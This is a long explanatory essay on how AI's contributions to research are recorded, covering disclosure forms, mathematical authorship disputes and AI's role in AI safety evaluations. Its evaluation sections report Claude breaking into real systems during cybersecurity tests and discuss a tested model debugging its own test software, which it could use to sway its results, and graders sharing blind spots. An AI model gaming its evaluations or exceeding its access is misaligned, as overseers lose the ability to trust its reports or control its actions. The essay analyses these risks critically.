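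It is less clear what those people should answer for if nobody can explain the model's reasoning. Caparelli Piochi would hold them responsible for the tests they designed to validate the result. Mirończuk sets a stricter standard: authors need not be able to produce the result unaided, but they should be able to say why the method suits the question without relying on the model's explanation. An epidemiologist who confirmed the weekend effect in a second hospital, but could not say why the model had used its method, would probably meet Caparelli Piochi's standard but not Mirończuk's.

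### Forms that authors fill in

AI Usage Cards are one attempt to get more detail from authors. According to the University of Göttingen's *What Are AI Usage Cards?*, the format comes from a 2023 paper by Jan Philip Wahle and four colleagues. The university runs a free website that generates a card in four sections. In the first, authors list the tools, their versions and how they accessed them. The next two cover AI's part in the research, such as proposing hypotheses, labelling data or writing code, and its part in the writing. The last covers risks, including whether anyone uploaded confidential material.

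A good card also records how people checked the output. In one of the university's samples, a model suggests which studies a review should include, and two reviewers independently check every suggestion. That description is far more useful than "AI-assisted", but it omits whether the reviewers saw the model's suggestion before reading each abstract. If they did, both might have deferred to it, as the analyst in the invented safety test might have deferred to the grader.

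DAISY ("Disclosure of AI-uSe in Your Research") is a web form that writes an author's AI disclosure for them. Its designers held four sessions with 11 academics, eight of whom had never written such a statement. One participant said they would never have thought to declare language improvements, then remembered having used AI to invent paper titles. The finished form lists six activities: ideation, coding, analysis, drafting, figures and tables, and language editing. For each, the author rates AI's support as none, low, medium or high, and can add a note. Other fields cover the tools, the data the author gave them, safeguards and human review.

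The designers then tested DAISY on 31 authors. Each chose a paper they had worked on, wrote a disclosure unaided, and then used the form. The researchers checked every statement for six elements that publishers ask for.

| | Unaided | DAISY, automatic text | DAISY, after the author's edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements included, out of six | 1.90 | 4.42 | 4.19 |
| Statements that located the AI use in the paper | 16% | 81% | 74% |
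| Statements that gave its extent | 13% | 74% | 71% |
| Average length in characters | 260 | 388 | 388 |
| Comfort with using the statement, out of 10 | 6.68 | 7.16 | 8.00 |
| Authors who preferred it | 9 | 7 | 15 |

The differences in comfort were not statistically significant. The gain in completeness was large, but some of it was inevitable because the form has fields for the elements the researchers counted. Practice may also have helped, since everyone wrote the unaided version first. Still, participants had just read a definition that mentioned five of the six elements when they wrote that version, and most participants left out most of those five.

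In one example from the study, the authors first wrote a statement without DAISY, reporting that ChatGPT had helped with grammar and that they had written all the content. With DAISY, they reported that AI had also drafted or rewritten text in a few places and generated or revised several figures or tables. The first statement was misleading, and going through a list of activities was enough to correct it.

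A list cannot prompt authors to report uses of AI that it leaves out. DAISY had no category for searching the literature, and three statements mentioned it only because their authors added it themselves. The ratings also measure quantity better than importance. The epidemiologist got the hypothesis from a single exchange with AI, and so might honestly rate its support for ideation as "low".

### A report on the conversation

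Both forms depend on what the author remembers. The dialog report in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* is based on the log of the conversation instead. Roland Hollós, who developed the method, packaged it as a set of instructions that an AI agent follows once the work is over. It goes roughly like this:

1. The researcher decides who the report is for, what must stay private, and whether it should describe the AI's mistakes bluntly or diplomatically.
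2. The agent numbers the turns of the conversation that have some content, and quotes the researcher's words exactly, in the original language.
3. It counts the corrections, meaning turns that changed the next technical step, the scope of the work or the conditions for accepting a result. Corrections of the AI by the human and of the human by the AI get separate counts, and changes of format don't count.
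4. It picks out the points where the project changed direction. Besides the two columns for human and AI contributions, each one gets the decisive quotation and a note on what the AI could have done better.
5. The researcher confirms the borderline cases, and the report gives the totals both with and without them.

The report contains no overall percentage for AI's contribution because a conceptual correction, thousands of lines of code and an author's final approval can't be measured in the same unit. Kim and colleagues did calculate AI's share, but only for the shaping of goals.

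Here is what each kind of record might show about the infection study:

| Record | What a reader would learn |
|---|---|
| CRediT | The epidemiologist had the idea, did the analysis and wrote the paper |
| Short disclosure | A language model assisted with data analysis |
| AI Usage Card | The model proposed the hypothesis and ran the analysis; how the epidemiologist checked them |
| DAISY | AI support was "low" for ideation, "high" for analysis and "none" for drafting, with brief notes |
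| Dialog report | The model proposed the hypothesis in turn 2; in turn 7 the epidemiologist removed a ward, for a reason the report quotes |

The dialog report is the only one that would reliably show the correction about the ward. It can also expose faults that don't show in the results, such as an AI that ran experiments before anyone had agreed on their design. But it covers only the conversation, so if a nurse had told the epidemiologist about the ward over lunch, the epidemiologist would get the credit. An AI agent also decides what counts as a change of direction, sometimes in a conversation it took part in.

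Hollós and his two co-authors have not evaluated the method, and they did not produce a dialog report for the small worked example in their paper. But they are unusually frank in their declaration of AI use. They say that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, drafted the manuscript and that they then revised it. Claude worked from an earlier version, the instruction files and the record of the example, and followed a plan the first author had approved. Readers therefore know who wrote the sentences, but not which of the paper's ideas came from Claude.

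### When AI writes the whole proof

Mathematicians have had to think harder about how to record AI's contributions because AI can now do the central part of their work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, produced a paper in arithmetic geometry without human intervention. In October 2026, OpenAI released 719 AI-generated manuscripts at once.

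The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) is mathematicians' main statement on the subject. It came out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. One worry behind it was secrecy. According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, Jim Portegies, who led the project, complained that technology companies often keep key details private. After Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof system had solved three competition problems, more than a year passed before its methods appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

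The declaration calls on mathematicians to include a section titled "Tool and computational resource disclosure" in their papers. The section covers language models, proof assistants (programs that check proofs written in a formal language) and other mathematical software. Credit and responsibility stay with people. Because models often reproduce ideas without attribution, authors must also try to find the sources and state where they could not.

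The declaration leaves the form of the disclosure open. Several researchers have proposed scales that would describe AI's part with one label:

| Proposal | Levels, from least AI to most | What determines the level |
|---|---|---|
| Caparelli Piochi | Tool; assistant; collaborator; autonomous discoverer | AI's autonomy and intellectual contribution, and how opaque its reasoning is |
| Zimmer and colleagues | Classical (no AI); consultant; typist; collaborator; research associate | How much of the working process the researcher hands over |
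| The Aletheia team | Primarily human; collaboration; essentially autonomous | Who supplied the core mathematics |

The scales can classify the same work differently. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti et al., 2026) puts someone who asks a chatbot for possible proof techniques at the "consultant" level, the lowest that involves AI. If the chatbot's answer contained the idea that made the proof possible, the Aletheia team would probably call the result a collaboration. If talking to an AI leads a mathematician to a key idea but the AI makes no mathematical contribution of its own, the team counts the result as primarily human, even if the research would not have happened without the conversation. To apply this rule, someone has to decide whether the AI supplied the idea or only prompted it, and the mathematician involved has an interest in the answer.

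The Aletheia team added a second scale for the importance of the result, from negligible novelty to a landmark breakthrough. Without it, readers could mistake a student exercise labeled "essentially autonomous" for a great discovery.

A label also cannot show which part was whose, so the team proposed short human–AI interaction cards. One covers a paper by Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo on independent sets, which are selections of points in a network with no two directly connected. Its entries amount to this:

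| Step | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | Asked for a proof of an inequality |
| 2 | Gemini Deep Think | Gave a fully correct solution |
| 3 | Human | Asked for a harder extension |
| 4 | Aletheia | Gave an outline with the crucial ideas and several key intermediate results |
| 5 | Human | Worked out the details and found new, simpler proofs |

Here the AI supplied the strategy and the human filled in the steps, the reverse of what many people would expect. Readers could not have learned this from the label "collaboration". Each card also links to the raw prompts and outputs. The team suggests that whenever AI's part was essential, authors should publish at least the exchanges that contain its key ideas.

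It is hard to judge how much a card leaves out. The team described the interactions behind its three cards as clean enough for the format, but when it tried to repeat the work with a different AI system, it called one of those interactions too messy to replicate exactly. The card for that interaction has five entries. So the raw files matter, even if few readers open them.

Logs of Aletheia's reasoning proved useful when it attempted 700 problems from a list of open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Some of its correct solutions turned out to be in the literature already. The team searched the logs to make sure that Aletheia had not copied them, and classed four as independent rediscoveries. But the logs cannot rule out that the model had absorbed an idea in training, because they cover only the session itself.

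### Astra's ten proofs

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published solutions by Astra, an unreleased model, to ten open problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* argues that naming human authors on a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and human intellectual work. OpenAI takes responsibility for the proofs' correctness but attributes the mathematical arguments to its system.

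The blog post *Quick clarification on authorship* objects that this contradicts the Leiden Declaration, which reserves both credit and responsibility for people. It quotes one of the declaration's authors, who calls it clever and "extremely political" to take all the responsibility and none of the credit. A reader makes a better objection in the comments, arguing that whoever gets the credit for a publication's strengths should also take the blame for its faults, and that blaming software achieves nothing. Another reader replies that people could list an AI as co-author and take responsibility for its part themselves.

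The dispute matters in practice because the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes leading computer science journals, requires every author to be an identifiable human who made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for the work. If OpenAI's account is accurate, it is doubtful that anyone qualifies as an author of these arguments. An author list has to show both who had the ideas and who is responsible for them, and here the two differ. A provenance record can list them separately. PROV, for example, has one relation for taking part in an activity and another for acting on someone's behalf.

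OpenAI's announcement is itself a record of AI-assisted work. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, argue that reviewers of such work should assess the whole workflow, including computing resources, human interventions and the history of review. Here is how the announcement compares with what they and others ask for:

| What the proposals ask for | What OpenAI's announcement contained |
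|---|---|
| Tools (Leiden Declaration) | An internal version of Astra, and the proof assistant Lean |
| Computing resources (Leiden Declaration) | A cost of roughly $2,000, at the prices of another model |
| Sources of the ideas (Leiden Declaration) | A claim that the main results had seen no progress for at least a decade, which experts disputed for two of them |
| Level of autonomy (Aletheia team) | In effect the highest, since the system generated the arguments |
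| Key prompts and outputs (interaction card) | A model's narration of its thinking for each solution, but no prompts |
| Human interventions (Jiang and colleagues) | People prepared the manuscripts with the model and helped with the Lean versions |
| Changes of direction (dialog report) | Nothing |

The company disclosed more than many authors do, but several entries are hard to use. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes the $2,000 as the total for all ten problems, while Willison (2026) understood it as the limit for each one. Willison also noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent money on without solving. The Aletheia team did publish its failures, reporting that 137 of the 200 answers to Erdős problems that it could grade were fundamentally flawed.

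The missing sources caused the most anger. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, told Scientific American that the proof about packing balls in high dimensions depends on an argument from a 2016 paper of his but presents it as new. He considers this effectively plagiarism. Another proof combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit in the paper, and blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI revised its announcement and promised small updates to the paper.

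Lean had checked a version of each of the ten results. This did not prevent the dispute, because Lean checks whether a proof is valid and cannot show who had the idea first.

### Why a checked proof doesn't need a known author

Lean has a small core program, the kernel, which checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, whether a person wrote the proof or a model found it after many failed attempts. Anyone with a computer can rerun the check. The number of problems Astra failed to solve is unknown, which makes its ability harder to judge but doesn't affect whether the ten theorems are true.

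The reader still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the author's claim. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* gives an example: "The largest value of *f*(*x*) = *xe*^(−*x*) on [0, ∞) is 0.37." The largest value is *f*(1) = 1/*e*, or about 0.3679, because the slope, (1 − *x*)*e*^(−*x*), is positive until *x* = 1 and negative afterwards. Lean proved the claim false if 0.37 means exactly 37/100, and true if it means a number that rounds to 0.37. Only the person making the claim can say which they meant. Bastounis and colleagues, whose work the paper builds on, proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a formal translation is faithful.

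Such mismatches are common. Aletheia gave 63 technically correct answers to the Erdős problems, but 50 of them answered a reading of the question that Erdős could not have intended, often a trivial one. A person had to notice this, but anyone with the right expertise can do so by comparing the question with the answer, without knowing how Aletheia worked.

Failed attempts at a proof do not weaken the one that succeeds, but the infection study's result is weaker evidence if the model tried other analyses and did not report them. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of suggesting that weekend staffing has an effect when it has none. If the model ran only that test, a positive result is fairly good evidence. If it tested 20 unrelated explanations, all of them false, and reported the best, the chance that at least one would look significant by luck is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The published table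 could be identical in both cases, even though the unreported analyses can make the result nearly worthless as evidence.

Checking the calculation doesn't solve this, because getting the same number from two statistics programs would show that the arithmetic was right but not that the analysis was sensible. The study also contains judgments that a reader can't easily repeat, such as whether a patient caught an infection in the hospital or arrived with it. If several doctors sorted the case notes separately, their mistakes would partly cancel out, but one model sorting all of them could make the same mistake hundreds of times. Readers therefore need to know who or what did the sorting.

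Not all mathematics is formally checked. Only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release had Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could have problems. Experts have to read the proofs without Lean versions, and they can disagree. In February, Aletheia attempted ten problems that mathematicians had set to test AI. Seven experts assessed its solution to the eighth problem, and five rated it correct.

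Some judgments about evidence, however, are easy to check from scratch. If the hospital released its records and case notes, another epidemiologist could sort the infections and test the staffing explanation without knowing what the model had done. Patient confidentiality will often prevent such a release, and readers then have to rely on the authors' account of how many explanations the model tried.

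## How is AI's part in AI safety evaluations recorded?

Readers of AI safety evaluations also have to rely on the authors' account, because the company that built the model usually doesn't publish the test conversations. Instead, it summarizes them in a system card, a report released with the model that describes its tests and their results. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it uses such tests to argue how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. AI does much of the work that goes into these documents, and sometimes that AI is the model being tested.

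Testing whether a new model deceives its users involves inventing situations that might lead it to deceive them, playing the user, grading the transcripts, fixing the test software, summarising the results and drafting the report. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in 2025, uses AI for the first three tasks. Staff write a short instruction, an "auditor" model builds a scenario from it and talks to the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the conversation. This lets a company grade thousands of conversations that its staff would not have time to read.

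### What one system card discloses

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model it released in February, covers these steps unevenly:

| Step | What Anthropic discloses | What its description leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Playing the user | A customer-service test uses simulated customers | Which model plays them |
| Grading against a checklist | Rubrics and preferences determine the scores in a finance test | Whether people or a model apply them |
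| Comparing answers | A test of professional tasks ranks models by blind comparison of their work | Who or what makes the comparison |
| Fixing the test software | Staff used Opus 4.6 extensively | Which tests it changed, and who checked the changes |
| Analysing results | Staff used Opus 4.6 for this too | Which results |
| Writing and approving the capability report | The teams that wrote and criticised it, and the two executives who decided | Whether any of them used AI |

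The fifth and sixth rows are hard to reconcile. Anthropic describes the capability report as the work of named teams, but the model may have produced some of the analysis behind it.

In the fourth row, Anthropic acknowledges that its staff, under time pressure, had Opus 4.6 debug the software used to test it. A model with goals its makers did not intend (a misaligned model) could use such work to influence its own test results. Anthropic doesn't think this was a significant risk, because it considers its training unlikely to produce dangerous goals of that kind and found no evidence of them in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, since some of the tests behind it may be ones the model helped to debug.

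A model can spoil a test without having hidden goals. Suppose the evaluation software crashes on long conversations, and the model fixes this by passing only the last 2,000 words to the grader. The crashes stop, but any deception earlier in the conversation no longer reaches the grader. An engineer in a hurry might approve the change, and Anthropic warns that teams may accept code they don't fully understand. Line-by-line records like Git AI's would show that a model wrote the fix, but to find out whether the fix did any harm, somebody would have to read a few long transcripts and compare their own verdicts with the grader's.

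Developers sometimes report such comparisons. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI described using a model with web access to grade factual claims. People who checked the grader's verdicts agreed with 75% of them, and OpenAI reported that in the other cases the grader tended to be better at finding real errors. In its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google reported that staff had reviewed the failures flagged by its automated safety tests, and that most were false alarms or not serious. That kind of review can reveal that a grader is too strict, but staff would also have to read the answers that passed to find out whether it is too lenient.

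### When a model grades its relatives

A grader may also favour its own work, which is called "self-preference". In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that models such as GPT-4 could often tell their own summaries from other authors'. When the researchers trained models to get better at this, the models also favoured their own summaries more strongly.

Anthropic reports tests for self-preference in its system card for Opus 4.6 and in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model announced in April. Self-preference is worth measuring, but a grader without any favouritism can still share a blind spot with the model it grades. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that different models' mistakes were becoming more alike as models improved. Two models from one company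 probably have a lot of training in common, so their agreement may reflect a shared assumption.

Agreement between graders can be misleading. Suppose a company uses two graders that each miss 10% of real deceptions. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of the deceptions get past both graders, and the graders agree on 82% of them. If the graders are closely related and the second misses half of what the first misses, 5% get past both, but the graders agree on 90%. Publishing only the agreement rate would make the related pair look better, even though more deceptions get past it.

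Readers can at least spot the problem if the record lists every grader's model and version. The company could estimate how much the problem matters by having people or another developer's model grade some of the same transcripts.

### Searching millions of transcripts

AI also does searches that would be impossible by hand. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. For eleven months, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging that would have brought these conversations to reviewers. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated some 133 million exchanges.

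The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 review everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen ones from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

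This record is quite good because it shows which model did the search, what it flagged and how much of that people read. But reading flagged transcripts can't show what Sonnet 5 missed. Random sampling, which worked for the invented test of 400 conversations, would help less here. If staff read 3,000 unflagged exchanges and found nothing, the 95% upper bound on the harmful share would be 0.1%, which is still 133,000 exchanges. Planting known examples among the transcripts and counting how many the model finds would be more informative.

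Anthropic later ran something close to that test, more or less by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. This search found all four known incidents and nothing else as severe.

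Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that catches a share *r* of incidents will find all four with probability *r*^4, which is still about 5% when *r* is 0.47. On this evidence alone, the search could have missed about half of any other incidents.

Anthropic also had a model review part of the August report, and its *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". According to The Next Web, the company gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or redacted too much of what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. It begins by noting that a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and describes the draft as candid and largely faithful.

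The review also contained three criticisms: one section was too reassuring, a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed, and Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. They are useful regardless of their source because the company could check them against its own files. The review's praise is less useful because it came from a model related to those being assessed and readers cannot check it.

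### Which AI answered?

Recording only "Claude" or "the model" may not be specific enough, and even people with full access to the logs can name the wrong model. A day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed an Opus 4.6 quotation that it had attributed to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 needed a similar correction two days after publication because several figures had "Mythos" in place of "Fable".

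Outside testers had a harder problem with Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5. It refused some of their test prompts, and the safeguards sent others to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Testers couldn't readily tell which model had answered. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so any score reported for Fable 5 there would have depended at least partly on Opus 4.8.

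Mixing the two models can change a safety finding as well as a score. Suppose a tester sends 500 requests for dangerous help and gets five dangerous answers, a rate of 1%. If the safeguards passed 400 of the requests to Opus 4.8, and all five dangerous answers came from the 100 that Fable 5 handled itself, then Fable 5's own rate was 5%. The 1% is the right figure for what the public can get from the product, but not for what Fable 5 would do if the safeguards failed. Even 5% may be too low for that, since the safeguards had probably passed the most dangerous requests to Opus 4.8.

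A process log therefore needs to identify both the model the tester requested and the model that produced each answer. Only the developer can reliably say which model produced an answer, because the tester sees only the text.

Anthropic's original plan for one safeguard would have made this even harder. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *System Card* quoted the launch version of the Fable 5 card, in which Anthropic planned to limit the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier AI without making this visible to the user. Nobody outside the company could have recorded that hidden drop in quality. The changelog in a later copy of the card shows that Anthropic replaced this plan with a safeguard that switches to an Opus model. A tester can record the switch if the developer reports it.

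### How much of the research did Claude lead?

Anthropic has also tried to measure AI's contribution to its research as a whole. This matters for safety because models that do much of the work on their successors could make capabilities grow faster than people can test them. In September 2026, the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes this estimate, along with measures of how people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

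IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic produced the number:

1. It drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other internal documents.
2. It organised them into 542 categories at several levels of detail.
3. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI was involved.
4. A separate Claude grader rated each one on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human involvement).

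On this scale, "leading" (AL4) is the level just below full autonomy. The AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt, and people only supervise. Anthropic put the share of work done this way at under 1% in February. By August, Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work Anthropic measured, but none of it was fully autonomous.

The 26% is thus a contribution log for an entire company, produced by models from the same family as the main contributor, Claude. The result is sensitive to small grading errors because most of the work falls in the category just below "leading". If the grader wrongly marked Claude as leading one in ten of the tasks on which it had only collaborated, the true percentage that Claude led, *L*, would satisfy *L* + 0.1 × (90 − *L*) = 26, which makes *L* about 19.

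The written records could also exaggerate Claude's role. A researcher might spend a week deciding which experiment to run and then type a single sentence to start it. The files would contain that sentence and everything Claude did afterwards, but perhaps nothing about the week. The dialog report on the infection study has the same weakness, since it could not include what a nurse said over lunch. The increase since February is harder to attribute to bias, because a constant bias would have raised both figures. For bias to explain the increase, the grader or the way staff kept records would have to have changed.

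Anthropic had earlier relied on people's impressions for a related question, with no better results. Opus 4.6 had reached the limits of most automated tests of whether it could do an entry-level researcher's job. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model could not do the job. None of the 16 thought the model could fully replace such a researcher, although some thought it might with powerful enough supporting software.

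In May 2026, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and noted that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if the 16 had been a random sample, a unanimous "no" would be compatible with up to 17% of staff disagreeing. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

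Anthropic could combine the two methods by asking staff to rate a random sample of the 542 categories without seeing Claude's ratings. If staff found that Claude led much less of the work than Claude's ratings indicated, the gap could mean that the grader overstates Claude's role or that staff overstate their own.

### What outside reviewers could check

METR has had different access for each of its reviews. For its March 2026 review of whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, METR (2026) received an unredacted version of the company's report and other materials. For the October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the August risk report. They could judge whether its argument was coherent, but could not check an AI grader's verdicts against the transcripts. Anthropic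 could have vetoed or redacted their review, but did neither. After reading examples that the company had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The 80% estimate measures something different from the 26%, but it is an outside judgment of how much AI contributes.

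Readers can't check that judgment, however, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

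Redaction can also make a conclusion look firmer than it was. The public version of the August report described AI's speed-up of Anthropic's research as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

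The outside reviewers use AI too. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Claude therefore probably helped with an independent check on how much Claude contributes. METR's reports need the same details about AI use as Anthropic's, including which analyses a model did and how people checked them.

METR depends on what a developer agrees to share, whereas an audit inspector can demand the file. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025 and none of Google DeepMind's. After the first review, METR acknowledged that its methods would not have worked against a developer that tried to game the review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but it had not done so when The Next Web wrote about the August report.

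Anthropic now plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. An evaluator with that access could have people grade a random sample of transcripts without seeing the AI grader's verdicts, then publish how often the people and the AI disagreed. Publishing that rate seems unlikely to help a competitor.

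## Do people disclose AI use when asked?

Most of the records described so far depend on people reporting their own AI use truthfully. Most tests of whether people do so come from academic publishing, because journals give authors explicit instructions and anyone can read the resulting papers.

Computer scientists disclose the most. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) examined two conferences. ICLR 2026, on machine learning, encouraged authors to add a section on AI use to their papers, while EMNLP 2025, on language processing, let them disclose in the paper or in a checklist. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found the lowest disclosure rate. About 70% of the 5,114 leading journals in the study had an AI policy, almost always one that required disclosure, but hardly any of the published papers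 searched contained a disclosure.

Other fields fall in between. In medicine, *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) counted disclosures at the BMJ Group, which made them compulsory in April 2024. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) did the same for 13 JAMA Network journals, which require every author to answer a question about AI. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) sampled engineering articles. *AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) searched economics working papers, which institutions release before journal review.

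| Texts | What authors had to do | Share with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR submissions, 2026 | Nothing, but the conference encouraged a separate section | 64% of 19,525 |
| EMNLP accepted papers, 2025 | Disclose in the paper or a checklist | 40% of 3,216 |
| Economics working papers, July to October 2026 | Mostly nothing | About 20% |
| BMJ Group submissions, April to November 2024 | Disclose and describe any AI use | 5.7% of 25,114 |
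| Engineering articles, 2025 | Depended on the publisher | 3.7% |
| JAMA Network submissions, September 2023 to May 2025 | Answer a question about AI | 2.7% of 82,829 |
| Papers in leading journals since 2023 | Usually disclose | 0.1% of 75,172 |

None of these figures is a compliance rate, because each includes people who did not use AI. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) compares its result with earlier studies that put AI use at 28% to 76%. If 28% of the BMJ authors used AI, about one user in five disclosed it, but if 76% used it, only one in thirteen disclosed it. Surveys of researchers usually measure general AI use, though, and someone who uses AI every week may not have used it on a particular paper.

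There is less evidence from courts. Since December 2023, the Federal Court of Canada has required a declaration in the first paragraph of any litigation document that contains AI-generated content. Reportedly, only three or four of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 had one. More filings than that probably contained AI text, but the rule doesn't apply to lawyers who only ask AI for suggestions and make the changes themselves, and nobody knows how many of the other filings needed a declaration. At least one did, in *Hussein v. Canada* (2025), where an immigration lawyer had relied on an AI research tool that invented cases and admitted this only after the court had issued four directions. The court ordered the lawyer to pay C$100 in costs.

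### Why the rates differ so much

Requiring authors to say whether they used AI does not ensure that they disclose it. The JAMA Network asked every author and got a disclosure rate of 2.7%, while ICLR only encouraged disclosure and got 64%. A compulsory question stops authors from overlooking the subject, but they can easily answer "no", and editors can rarely check. The two rates are not directly comparable, because ICLR's authors were writing later, when more people used AI. The JAMA Network's own rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2% during the study. Many of ICLR's authors also build language models for a living and may see little shame in using one.

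Actual use differs between fields too. Liang (2025) estimated that language models had modified up to 22% of computer science papers, compared with up to 9% in mathematics.

The disclosure rate seems to depend a good deal on where authors have to disclose. Cokyasar found disclosures in 98 engineering articles from 2025, and 79 of them came from Elsevier, which asks for a separate declaration in the manuscript. The rate was 7.0% at Elsevier and 1.3% elsewhere. This difference probably also explains part of the gap between Cokyasar's result and He and Bu's, because He and Bu got their copies mostly from open-access sources, which left out many Elsevier articles. They also searched only the methods and acknowledgments sections, so they could have missed separate declarations.

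Some disclosures may never reach readers. Authors declared AI use in 4.1% of submissions to *JAMA Network Open*, but *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that only 15 of 7,251 articles in that journal (0.2%) disclosed AI help with writing in their acknowledgments. The two figures should differ somewhat, because the study's sample starts in January 2022, before ChatGPT, and its count leaves out uses such as coding. Still, a twentyfold difference suggests that some of what authors tell editors is never published.

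Many newspaper journalists may never have been asked to disclose AI use. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran detection software on 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025 and flagged 9.1% as at least partly AI-written. They then read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found only seven that disclosed AI use. But 186 of those 200 newspapers had no public policy on AI, so the low disclosure rate is stronger evidence that rules are missing than that journalists are breaking them.

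A high disclosure rate can also be less informative than it looks. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions with no authors in common. According to the statement, a language model polished the text and had no part in the ideas, methods or experiments. This may be true of some of the papers, but their authors evidently didn't write the statement to describe their own work, and an AI detector flagged it as AI-generated.

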